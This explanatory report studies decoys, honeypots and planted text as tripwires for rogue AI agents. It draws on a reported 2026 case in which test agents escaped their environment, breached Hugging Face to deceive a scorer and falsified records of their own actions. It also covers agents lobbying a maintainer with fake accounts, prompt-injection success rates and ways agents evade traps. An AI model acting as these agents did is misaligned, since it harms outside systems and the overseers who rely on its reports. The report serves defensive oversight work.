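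In May, agents stuck on training tasks with missing files had started leaving notes for one another on that service. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July.

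By the next day, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board there. The best count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers working for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

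On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid keys, while METR mentions two. Early on 11 July, the agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, and that afternoon they ran their first command there. Within 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

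The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to get the answers. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the secret values, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any value obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. METR also found that some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

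A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

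OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its test, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week. By 23 July, it had shut down the research model's known workloads and locked away the weights.

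### Two more disclosures in August

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries at two outside testers, one of which was the security company Irregular. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Irregular meant to isolate its test from the internet but misconfigured it, and the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke into it.

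The other tester was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that this was therefore not an escape from a sandbox, although the agents did take unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and then found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

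*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake accounts to lobby a maintainer, who refused.

### Where the agents would have met a decoy

The first two columns below come from OpenAI's timeline. The third column is inferred and lists a decoy that would have been on the agents' known route.

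| Date | What the agents did | Possible decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Took control of the package service | A fake administrator key stored in the service |
| 8 July | Started a new message board | A planted note offering a fake key |
| 9–10 July | Found leaked credentials on public pages | Fake keys on pages of the same kind |
| 11–13 July | Collected credentials inside Hugging Face | Fake keys among Hugging Face's real ones |
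| 19 July | Obtained access to OpenAI's store of secrets | A fake secret in the store |

The public pages look like the best place for a decoy. The agent that found the Hugging Face keys checked what each account could do before it shared them, and that check would have set off a decoy. The alarm would have come about 19 hours before the server first revealed internal data and 30 hours before the first command, whereas the median warning in Tracebit's experiment was eight minutes. But strangers' programs also search public pages for leaked keys and would set off most of the alarms. To exclude these, OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face to report only attempts from OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face did find the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation, but this filter would have missed the requests that the agents sent through other companies' machines.

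A planted note on the message board might have caught many more agents, because they readily tried what other agents recommended. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack joined it. Copies of the same model would be expected to behave alike, although the agents also influenced one another. But a single agent that recognised a fake key could also have protected hundreds of others by posting a warning on the board. METR describes agents giving newcomers a similar warning, not to look at information that they thought would disqualify them.

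The other traps would probably have done less. OpenAI had turned off the hacking filters, so text about hacking would not have triggered them. Neither model seems to have been a version trained never to refuse, so text on another forbidden subject might have stopped some agents. Flooding the agents with text looks hopeless, because by 20 July the part of the package service that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders, and the agents had still found one another's messages.

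An earlier alarm might not have prevented the attack. Staff had investigated an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. On 5 July, they found an administrator account that agents had created, and testing resumed two days later. Real warnings are easy to dismiss in a hacking test, because trying out passwords is part of the assignment. A decoy therefore has to be somewhere the assignment gives agents no reason to go, and whoever receives the alarm has to know that and have the authority to stop the test.

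OpenAI is now adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is about as much warning as a decoy key might have given, and the monitoring doesn't depend on the agent finding anything. But the estimate was made with hindsight, and the method works only where the developer can read the reasoning.

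The attack is a reason to correct the earlier example of one rogue agent among 100,000 sessions. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would have produced 30 false alarms, compared with as many as 1,200 true ones. Many copies of a model that face the same impossible tasks and can talk to one another may go rogue together, and a sudden cluster of alarms would be much more convincing than a single one.

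Decoys would have been less useful in the August cases. Irregular's agent believed it was attacking its assigned target, so it had no need for stolen keys. A simple connection check before each run could have revealed the misconfiguration. AISI's agents were free to use the internet, and an agent can invent people and write to a maintainer without touching a fake credential.

### What remains after an escape

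The July agents acted outside OpenAI's systems while OpenAI still ran them. An agent could also copy its weights and run them elsewhere, though Sourbut classes this as hypothetical. Someone could then retrain the copy. The table rates how likely a tripwire based on each weakness is to give the developer usable evidence in these situations. Nobody has tested these tripwires on an escaped agent, so the ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

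| Location | Weakness | Inside the developer's systems | Outside, run by the developer | Copied weights | Copied and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | Belief in decoys and planted facts | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Weights and tokenizer | Errors with hidden characters and glitch tokens | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Weights and tokenizer | Obedience to planted orders | Poor | Poor | Poor | Unknown |
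| Weights and tokenizer | Trained refusals | Fair | Fair | Poor | None |
| Weights and tokenizer | Answers to planted identifying questions | Little needed | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Harness | Trouble with floods of text | Poor | Poor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Harness | Time limits and other marks | Good | Fair | None | None |
| Provider's filter | Blocks on forbidden subjects | Fair | Fair | None | None |

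A developer can put decoys on every likely route inside its own systems and keep the logs where agents can't alter them. Outside those systems, it depends on public pages and cooperative partners, but it can still match the use of a fake key to a session and pause that session. If the agent runs from copied weights, the developer has no session records, but the agent still needs passwords and computers, so decoys should still attract it. Retraining could make the agent more suspicious, but probably also less effective.

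**Hidden characters and glitch tokens.** These errors mainly show that the visitor was a model, and they disappear when a script copies the text. The July agents wrote scripts constantly, so even the first two ratings are only fair. A copied model keeps its tokenizer and its habits, although a new harness may strip the hidden characters. Someone who retrains the model could repair its glitch tokens or teach it to copy more carefully, but replacing the tokenizer would be much more work.

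The developer's honest agents may also obey planted orders, and developers train their models to ignore such orders, so the trap becomes less effective as that training improves. Both points still hold if the agent is running outside the developer's systems or on copied weights. Retraining might strengthen the model's resistance to planted orders or accidentally damage it.

**Trained refusals.** The developer can see a refusal and identify the session while it runs the model itself, though honest agents refuse as well. A copy running elsewhere may still refuse, but the developer will learn of the refusal only if it happens while the agent is visiting a decoy. Someone who retrains a stolen model for hacking would probably remove its refusals first.

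A developer normally knows which model is running on its own systems, but after a break-in elsewhere, a model's answer to a question designed to identify it could be very useful. In July, a known answer recorded by a decoy server might have connected the attack to OpenAI days earlier. The same answer could reveal a stolen copy if the copy encountered the question and answered it mid-task. A hostile owner could retrain the copy to remove most such answers, along with its response to a secret shutdown signal.

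The developer's harness probably trims floods of text, and the developer can pause its agents anyway. A copied model might run in a cruder harness that doesn't trim the text, or in a better one. Retraining the weights doesn't determine which harness the copy runs in.

A developer can give its harness an unusual time limit and use that limit to recognise its own agent at a decoy. This becomes less reliable once the agent works through other machines. On Hugging Face's servers, for example, the agents used a script that fetched new commands every five seconds, so the timing of many requests came from the script instead of OpenAI's harness. A copy of the weights running in another harness would not have the unusual time limit.

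The provider's filter can stop an agent wherever it acts, as long as the agent's text passes through the provider's service and the filter is on. METR thinks OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the July agents' actions if the filters had been on. A copy running outside that service has no such filter, even if nobody has retrained it.

Forbidden text can also hinder investigators. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to run an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. If a developer scatters refusal triggers through its systems, the triggers would appear in the logs after an attack and could stop the developer's models from analysing them.

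The two left-hand columns also differ from the others in what the developer can do after an alarm. OpenAI ended its agents' activity by shutting down the model. If the same alarm had come from a copy on a stranger's server, OpenAI would have learned that its weights were outside its control, but the alarm would not have given it a way to shut the copy down.

### Traps for a copy on the loose

An agent running on copied weights needs a steady supply of computing power, so a developer could set up a honeypot that looks like a service for renting computers, and also place decoys inside networks the agent might enter. Besides raising an alarm, a honeypot that keeps the agent busy for a while can record how the agent works and help estimate how many copies are active. A whole decoy network would reveal more than a single fake login, because the agent would have to explore it.

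Planting text to disable the agent is a weaker plan. An ordinary defender usually needs access to a model's weights or hundreds of attempts to find text that reliably disrupts it, and the agent may not stay long enough for either. The defender also has to guess in advance what the agent will read, and the agent's operator can filter or rephrase incoming text before it reaches the model.

A developer facing its own model has the weights, so it avoids the first difficulty but not the other two. Such text is therefore best kept as a backup for narrow points that the agent can hardly avoid, such as the package service in July. Once an agent reaches the open internet, a developer can no longer count on such a point.

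### Traps inside the agent's own tools

A developer can also place decoys in the list of tools it gives its agent, which an outside defender cannot do. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) combines three kinds of trap. It adds three fake tools, including one that supposedly exports all user data. It plants five fake credentials and checks whether any appear in the agent's actions. It also compares values such as bank account numbers with an approved list. The checks add less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call.

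Rassul and Rashid built the system to detect honest agents that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions. They tested it in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The system detected 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini figure needs some caution, since another test in the same paper found no successful attacks on that model. The paper must be using two definitions of success.

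The system raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs on GPT-4o-mini. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.79 percent, which would mean 790 false alarms a day for a developer with 100,000 daily sessions.

Most of the alarms came from the list of approved values rather than from decoys. On GPT-4o-mini, the list raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files containing them. A list of approved values suits an agent that makes bank transfers, but the July agents could run almost any command through a terminal, and no developer could list every acceptable one.

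The system also worked fairly well against attackers who knew about it. Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks designed to avoid detection, some with full knowledge of the traps, and ran them on four models. The system detected all 43 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and no attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini. On two open models, it missed 7 of the 41 successful attacks. Agents called the fake tools 87 times in these tests, even though some attacks warned them that a tool was a trap.

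A rogue agent might behave quite differently from a hijacked one, which carries out somebody else's order and has no particular reason to worry about getting caught. An agent pursuing its own aim would see the fake tools in its list from the start, and Rassul and Rashid gave those tools blatantly criminal names so that honest agents would leave them alone.

A developer could give the tripwire a more tempting name, such as one that suggests an emergency internet connection. But an honest agent stuck on a task with a missing file might well try it. Whether that counts as a false alarm is debatable, since the July attack grew out of such attempts and a developer might be glad to learn of them early. The developer would still have to treat the alarm as a sign of a broken task as often as a sign of a dangerous agent.

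### Testing on the right model

The developer's largest advantage is that it knows the model, but it can easily test its traps on the wrong version. The model behind most of the July attack was a prototype that only a few people at OpenAI used. A developer would have to test its traps on such prototypes as well as on the models it sells.

An agent's instructions and harness also affect its behavior. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. A trap that works in the product may therefore fail in the laboratory, or the reverse. Outsiders can't easily check this for the July case because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

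### What the agent knows and suspects

A developer's model may have learned about the traps from its training data, or may look them up online. The July agents similarly used the public paper on ExploitGym to work out how the scorer might judge them.

The agents drew the wrong conclusion from it. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. They believed a scorer would inspect their work, and they spent days trying to deceive the scorer instead of following the rules. A developer therefore can't assume that telling agents about tripwires will deter them. The false belief also directed the work of hundreds of agents for days, which is encouraging for developers who want to plant false beliefs deliberately.

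An agent that knows how the method works can't tell from that alone which of a thousand passwords is fake. A developer can also choose new decoys at random for each system, so a document about last month's decoys is of little use.

Agents may also suspect that their whole surroundings are a test. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a software package as part of an exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the model reasoned that this would be an actual attack, and "not okay", if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no part in the exercise.

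Suspicion made that agent bolder. An agent that thinks it is in a game might treat a decoy as part of the game and use it, which would set off the alarm. Another might conclude that somebody is watching and leave the decoy alone until it believes the situation is real.

This second possibility undermines the developer's main advantage. If the agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, trials of a tripwire will mostly measure how it acts when it thinks it is being tested. The measured catch rate could be too low, because the agent avoids bait it would take elsewhere, or too high, because it recognizes the exercise and takes the bait to go along with it.

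Reading the model's reasoning can help. The July agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and a developer could discard trials in which the agent mentions a test. That would leave fewer trials, and it would miss any agent that suspects a test but doesn't write that down. Leaving decoys in ordinary working systems for months would give more realistic evidence, but only about honest agents, unless one goes rogue.

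## How long each weakness lasts

A tripwire that works on one model may fail on its successor. Anthropic released versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 of its Opus model between November 2025 and July 2026, about one every two months. Glitch tokens have persisted through three years of new models, but Anthropic's refusal string had stopped working by May 2026, two months after a Wikipedia editor used it to halt an agent.

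### Are the weaknesses built in?

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect their seven weaknesses to persist because each follows from something basic in how language models work. Training to predict the next token favours common patterns, so models will stay biased towards famous vulnerabilities. A model has no internal way to check a file against reality, so it will keep accepting false ones. It writes one token at a time, which in their view commits it to a single path. It also has to produce a probable output even when it has no basis for an answer, so it will keep making up passwords.

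This argument is better at explaining why the faults arise than at predicting how often they will occur, because training, tools and the harness can greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing its architecture. For example, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argued that even reasoning models would follow a path to its end, because they generate text in order without revisiting earlier steps. The models that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 also write one token at a time, but they abandoned a trail of nested folders after two actions.

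Pasquini and colleagues consider prompt injection generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and they say it reveals the trap. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues partly agree, since they also doubted that injection would last and put more hope in false information. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* depend on agents accepting a server's stated requirements, which is one of the seven weaknesses.

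To compare the two approaches, Pasquini and colleagues built four versions of a decoy server. The first was their usual trap, which opens a session only after the visitor names its model. The second dropped that requirement and included an address that recorded anything sent to it. The other two added a planted order to the second version, telling the agent to send the names of its model and harness to that address. One of these orders addressed the agent as Mixtral, a different model. The researchers copied the wording from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. Claude Opus 5, two GLM models and two DeepSeek models attacked each version three times, for 60 runs in total.

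Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the naming requirement and in none of the 30 with planted orders. The researchers read the agents' reasoning and interviewed them afterwards to find out what they suspected. They left out 20 runs in which the agent had looked up the server's network name, which contained the word "trap". In the 21 remaining runs with a planted order, every agent called the text a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 also called the server a honeypot or trap because of it. They kept attacking but told their operators, and one recommended "flagging in the report as an intentional trap". No agent treated the naming requirement as hostile during the attack, although 2 of 9 called it suspicious when asked later.

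The planted order scored zero out of 30, but it worked better than that as a tripwire. The agents sent 27 messages to the recording address, which were empty or contained a placeholder or the name Mixtral. An ordinary visitor has no reason to send anything there, so each message could have raised an alarm. The order's wording was also two years old and public, so developers had had plenty of time to train against it. A newly worded order might do better, though Pasquini and colleagues expect that anyone who optimised one would end up with something like their naming requirement.

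### A record of repairs

The dates below are those of early published reports, which may not be the very first.

| Weakness | Early report | Repair or countermeasure | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions that trip up chatbots | 2023 | Step-by-step reasoning and tools | Little use against an agent with a terminal |
| Invisible characters | 2022 | Harnesses that strip them, scripts that copy exactly | Models usually overlook hidden text; nobody has repeated the password test on current models |
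| Glitch tokens | 2023 | Repairs to individual tokens | Ten open models failed to repeat about 7 to 10 percent of their tokens |
| Trouble with long inputs | 2024 | Larger context windows, trimming, summaries | Simple searches mostly succeed, harder tasks still suffer |
| Obedience to orders in tool output | 2023 | Training and filters | Rare in the newest Claude models, more common elsewhere |
| Refusals set off by planted text | 2025 | Fewer needless refusals, filters in the harness | The best triggers still stopped most attacks in July |
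| Belief in decoys | Before language models | Sceptical instructions | Still strong when the decoy is consistent |

Single-question tests lasted the shortest time. In 2023, researchers proposed telling a chatbot from a person by asking, for instance, how often a letter occurs in a jumbled string. People could count the letters, but the chatbots of the time often failed because they received text as tokens instead of letters. Some models still miscount characters when they answer without step-by-step reasoning, but an agent with a terminal can count them with one command.

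Ayzenshteyn and colleagues compare their traps to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, because a defender can invent new traps as old ones fail. But websites have had to keep replacing their puzzles as programs learned to solve them, and a developer would likewise have to keep replacing its traps as its own model improved.

Glitch tokens have lasted much longer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reported theirs to Meta, Mistral and TII, the institute behind the Falcon models, in April 2025, and planned to withhold the working examples until a month after publication. A developer can repair the reported tokens, but the next model may have a new vocabulary with new glitch tokens. The failures found in ten open models in 2026 suggest that developers don't routinely check for glitch tokens.

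Ayzenshteyn and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Boucher and others that used invisible characters to mislead language software. The weakness persists partly because some of these characters have legitimate uses in text, but agents that copy text with scripts can already bypass the password trap.

An upgrade can bring back a weakness that a developer thought was fixed. According to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but worse at finding several facts scattered through a long text.

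Refusal triggers, such as a question about weapons left in a password store, may still work on models that rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. Opus 4.8 already completed 99.82 percent of harmless and dual-use security tasks in Claude Code, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. Yet in every run, Tracebit's trigger kept Opus 4.8 from becoming administrator. Anthropic ran its test without the extra safeguards that may accompany a released model, so a filter could account for the difference. If so, refusal triggers could keep working even as the model's own judgement improves.

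### The fall in obedience to planted orders

In 2024, planted orders meant to change GPT-4o's role or aims succeeded 74 percent of the time when Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used some of their best combinations of text and hiding place. A reminder to follow the original instructions reduced this to 52 percent.

Anthropic has since published rates for many Claude models. Its tests have changed too often for a single series, so each row below compares models on one test. The figures come directly from Anthropic, except the one for Sonnet 4.6, which VentureBeat took from an Anthropic system card. All the figures are for models without extra safeguards.

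| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, November 2025 | Sonnet 4: 13.8% | Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
| Web browsing, May 2026 | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Opus 4.8: 31.5% |
| Web browsing, July 2026 | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.7% |
| Coding, July 2026 | Opus 4.8: 7.0% | Opus 5: 0.6% |
| Controlling a screen, July 2026 | Opus 4.8: 7.1% | Opus 5: 0.5% |

In the November test, Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. By July, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browsing scenarios when Anthropic turned on its strongest protection, which checks incoming text for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions.

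Other developers' models resist attacks less well than Anthropic's. The security company Gray Swan worked with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes on a test with 1,130 attacks that had fooled several models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic published these figures and has an interest in them, but it tested Claude without extra safeguards and tested its rivals through their public services, which may have had some.

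There is less published evidence for OpenAI and Google. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks through the connectors that link the model to other services. Anthropic warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models on Gray Swan's test, because the attacks came from a competition that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan test, attack success rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92 percent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt and 63 percent of the time within 100 attempts.

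More capable models aren't always more resistant. In the July browsing test, Claude Mythos 5 obeyed planted orders in 29.7 percent of attempts, while the smaller Sonnet 5 did so in 0.9 percent. Resistance also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it controlled a screen, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance, and it has dropped one benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

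These attackers could try repeatedly, whereas a developer's planted order may get one chance. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Planting 15 orders would help less than the single-attempt rate suggests. If attempts on Sol were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38 percent of the time, but Gray Swan measured 20 percent.

Gray Swan's orders called for serious harm, such as destroying data or sending money. A model might more readily obey a harmless order to fetch a page, and the 27 messages to Pasquini's recording address are weak evidence that it would. The developer's filters are another obstacle because they inspect tool output for planted orders before the model acts. But a developer could also use the filter's record of a known planted text to learn which session had read it.

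According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The falling success rates are consistent with this. An attack that succeeds 0.2 percent of the time is still useful to criminals who can try it thousands of times, but it is nearly useless for a tripwire.

### Agents that know about the traps

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who had read their work could escape the traps. They tried eight ways of preparing PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, with 2,000 examples, half of which contained traps. The final test used the same examples reworded by GPT-4o, so it should have been easy.

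| Preparation | Traps that still worked | Harmless text rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.92% | – |
| Excerpts from the paper added to each input | 78.14% | 8.83% |
| Similar traps added to each input | 74.02% | 8.08% |
| Simple text classifier | 70.39% | 5.75% |
| Majority vote among the detectors | 14.19% | 25.07% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 10.69% | 49.17% |
| Larger language-based classifier | 5.00% | 66.08% |
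| Warning in the instructions | 1.04% | 94.12% |
| Optimised defensive text before each input | 0.35% | 99.02% |

The two most effective preparations worked by making the agent reject nearly everything. With the excerpts from the paper, the agent flagged harmless text slightly more often than traps. Only the majority vote flagged traps much more often than harmless text, at 82.46 percent versus 25.07 percent.

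Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that an agent must either fall for some traps or be too suspicious to do its job. Their results on other models suggest that how much suspicion interferes with an agent's work depends heavily on the model. The same warning made Llama 3.1 70B reject 29 percent of harmless text, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o, and 21 percent of traps still worked on Llama. When given excerpts from the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected only 8 percent of harmless text, but 49 percent of traps worked on it. Much of GPT-4o's rejection of harmless text was probably an overreaction specific to that model.

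Traps would probably hinder a 2026 model less than an older one. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, a sceptical Claude Opus 4.8 never fell for a planted secret, yet it still broke into most of the undefended applications. In the experiment with AgentDojo's wording, agents recognised the planted instruction and carried on with the attack. Attack agents also recognise known honeypots far more often when their prompts list the telltale signs. Nobody has repeated the full test with its eight preparations on a current model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

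Better judgement helps an agent spot a trap only if the trap differs from genuine text in some way the agent can see. Suppose a developer creates fake and real passwords with the same program and puts both in the same kind of file. Any rule that makes an agent reject a third of the fake passwords will also make it reject about a third of the real ones. Better models can spot an order that makes no sense or a note that sounds too helpful, but greater intelligence alone won't help them tell which of two equally random strings is fake if the surrounding text looks equally real.

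### Keeping a fault that criminals can use

A developer has good reason to remove most of these weaknesses, because they also affect its honest agents. For example, an assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page may send a customer's private messages to a criminal. Anthropic describes preventing this as "one of our highest priorities", and it publishes its results beside those of its competitors. To keep such a weakness as a tripwire, staff responsible for catching rogue agents would have to ask colleagues to leave in place a fault that customers and rivals can measure.

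Some simple arithmetic shows how bad the bargain can be. Let q be the share of planted orders that the model obeys. If honest agents read h hostile orders a year, criminals hijack qh sessions. If rogue agents read r of the developer's own planted orders, the developer catches qr of them. The number of hijacked sessions for each rogue one caught is

qh / qr = h / r,

which doesn't depend on q. Making the model more obedient catches more rogue agents and loses more honest ones in the same proportion.

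If the earlier developer runs 100,000 sessions a day and its model reads a hostile order in one of every 10,000, h is about 3,650 a year. If one rogue agent a year reads a planted order, the developer accepts 3,650 hijacked sessions for each rogue agent it catches. If 700 agents went rogue together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the ratio would fall to about five to one. These inputs are invented, and some hijackings would do little damage, but a developer would need very unusual numbers to justify keeping its model obedient to strangers.

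The conflict is milder for other weaknesses. Losing an invisible character while copying a password rarely harms a customer, so a developer can leave that fault unfixed. Developers have more reason to fix glitch tokens, which can weaken a model's safety training. With refusals, a developer wants to keep its model from discussing biological weapons, but also wants customers' agents to keep working after reading a stray sentence about such weapons. Decoy passwords don't require special gullibility, because useful agents often have to try passwords they find.

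Keeping the weakness only in copies that the developer's own staff use is risky, because those copies also read outside web pages and software packages and may have access to the company's most sensitive systems. Training an identifying response into the weights is a better compromise, since it does little harm even if the secret leaks.

### Secrecy, rotation and retesting

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reject secrecy as a long-term strategy, writing that "Security through obscurity is unsustainable". They published their traps and the program that plants them so that others could find and fix the underlying faults. A developer can agree that keeping the method secret is unsustainable and still keep secret which passwords are decoys.

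Even that secrecy can end with a single encounter. The agent that flagged the recording address in its report did so in case other agents reached the same server.

Rotation limits that damage by replacing decoys before or after somebody recognises them. It takes little effort for random passwords and usernames, but a lot for responses trained into the weights. In the 2024 tests, even rewording the traps was often enough, since GPT-4o fell for 74 percent of them after seeing close variants. A stronger model might generalise better from the same examples. Rotation also stops working once the underlying weakness is gone, because a model that has learned to ignore planted orders will ignore new ones too.

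A routine improvement to the model or harness could remove a weakness and disable the tripwire that relies on it. Nobody would notice without retesting, because a tripwire that no longer works looks exactly like one that no rogue agent has touched. The developer therefore needs to repeat its trials on every new model, including internal prototypes, and after changes to the harness.

Testing a trap takes more than a handful of trials, but not a large number. If a trap works in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its true success rate is at least 86 percent with 95 percent confidence. The naming requirement's 14 successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent.

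Retesting may become less reliable as models become better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's estimates, based on models' internal activity, of how often suspicion of a test influenced a substantive choice. The estimate rose from 32 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5 to 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this changes behaviour, or by how much. A model that suspects more tests may also suspect more decoys, though these audits didn't measure that.

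Retesting is the most important of the three methods, because secrecy and rotation don't help if the model no longer reacts to the trap. A sensible routine would be to retest each type of trap on every model release, then plant new, secret examples of the types that still work.

### Which weaknesses will last longest

The list below ranks the weaknesses by how long each is likely to remain useful as a tripwire, longest first. The order is a judgement based on uneven evidence, and it is especially uncertain for the middle entries.

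1. Belief in decoys will probably last for years. An agent has to use files and passwords that it can't fully verify, and a well-made decoy gives it nothing to detect. Individual decoys will still go stale, and models that constantly suspect a test may become more cautious.
2. Planted identifying responses can last as long as the developer keeps them secret and trains them into each new model. The same is true of unusual time limits in its harness. The developer controls both, so no outside repair will remove them from its own copies, although a thief might.
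3. Refusals should remain available for some time, because developers intend to keep their models from helping with the most dangerous subjects. Particular triggers may last only months. Models and filters are also likely to get better at distinguishing a found sentence from a request.
4. Errors with glitch tokens and invisible characters may continue through several more generations, since new vocabularies can create new faults and few customers complain about them. Their usefulness will probably end sooner than the faults themselves, because agents increasingly copy text with scripts.
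5. Trouble with long inputs will persist on difficult tasks, but harnesses already trim most floods. The weakness is too variable between models, and too hard to observe from outside, for a developer to count on it beyond the model it has just tested.
6. Obedience to planted orders is nearly finished as a tripwire for the newest Claude models. It may work for a few more releases on models with weaker resistance, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, but every developer has a strong reason to remove it.
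7. Single questions about letters and counting have already failed against agents with tools. They could still expose a simple chatbot, which is not the kind of program that breaks out of a test environment.
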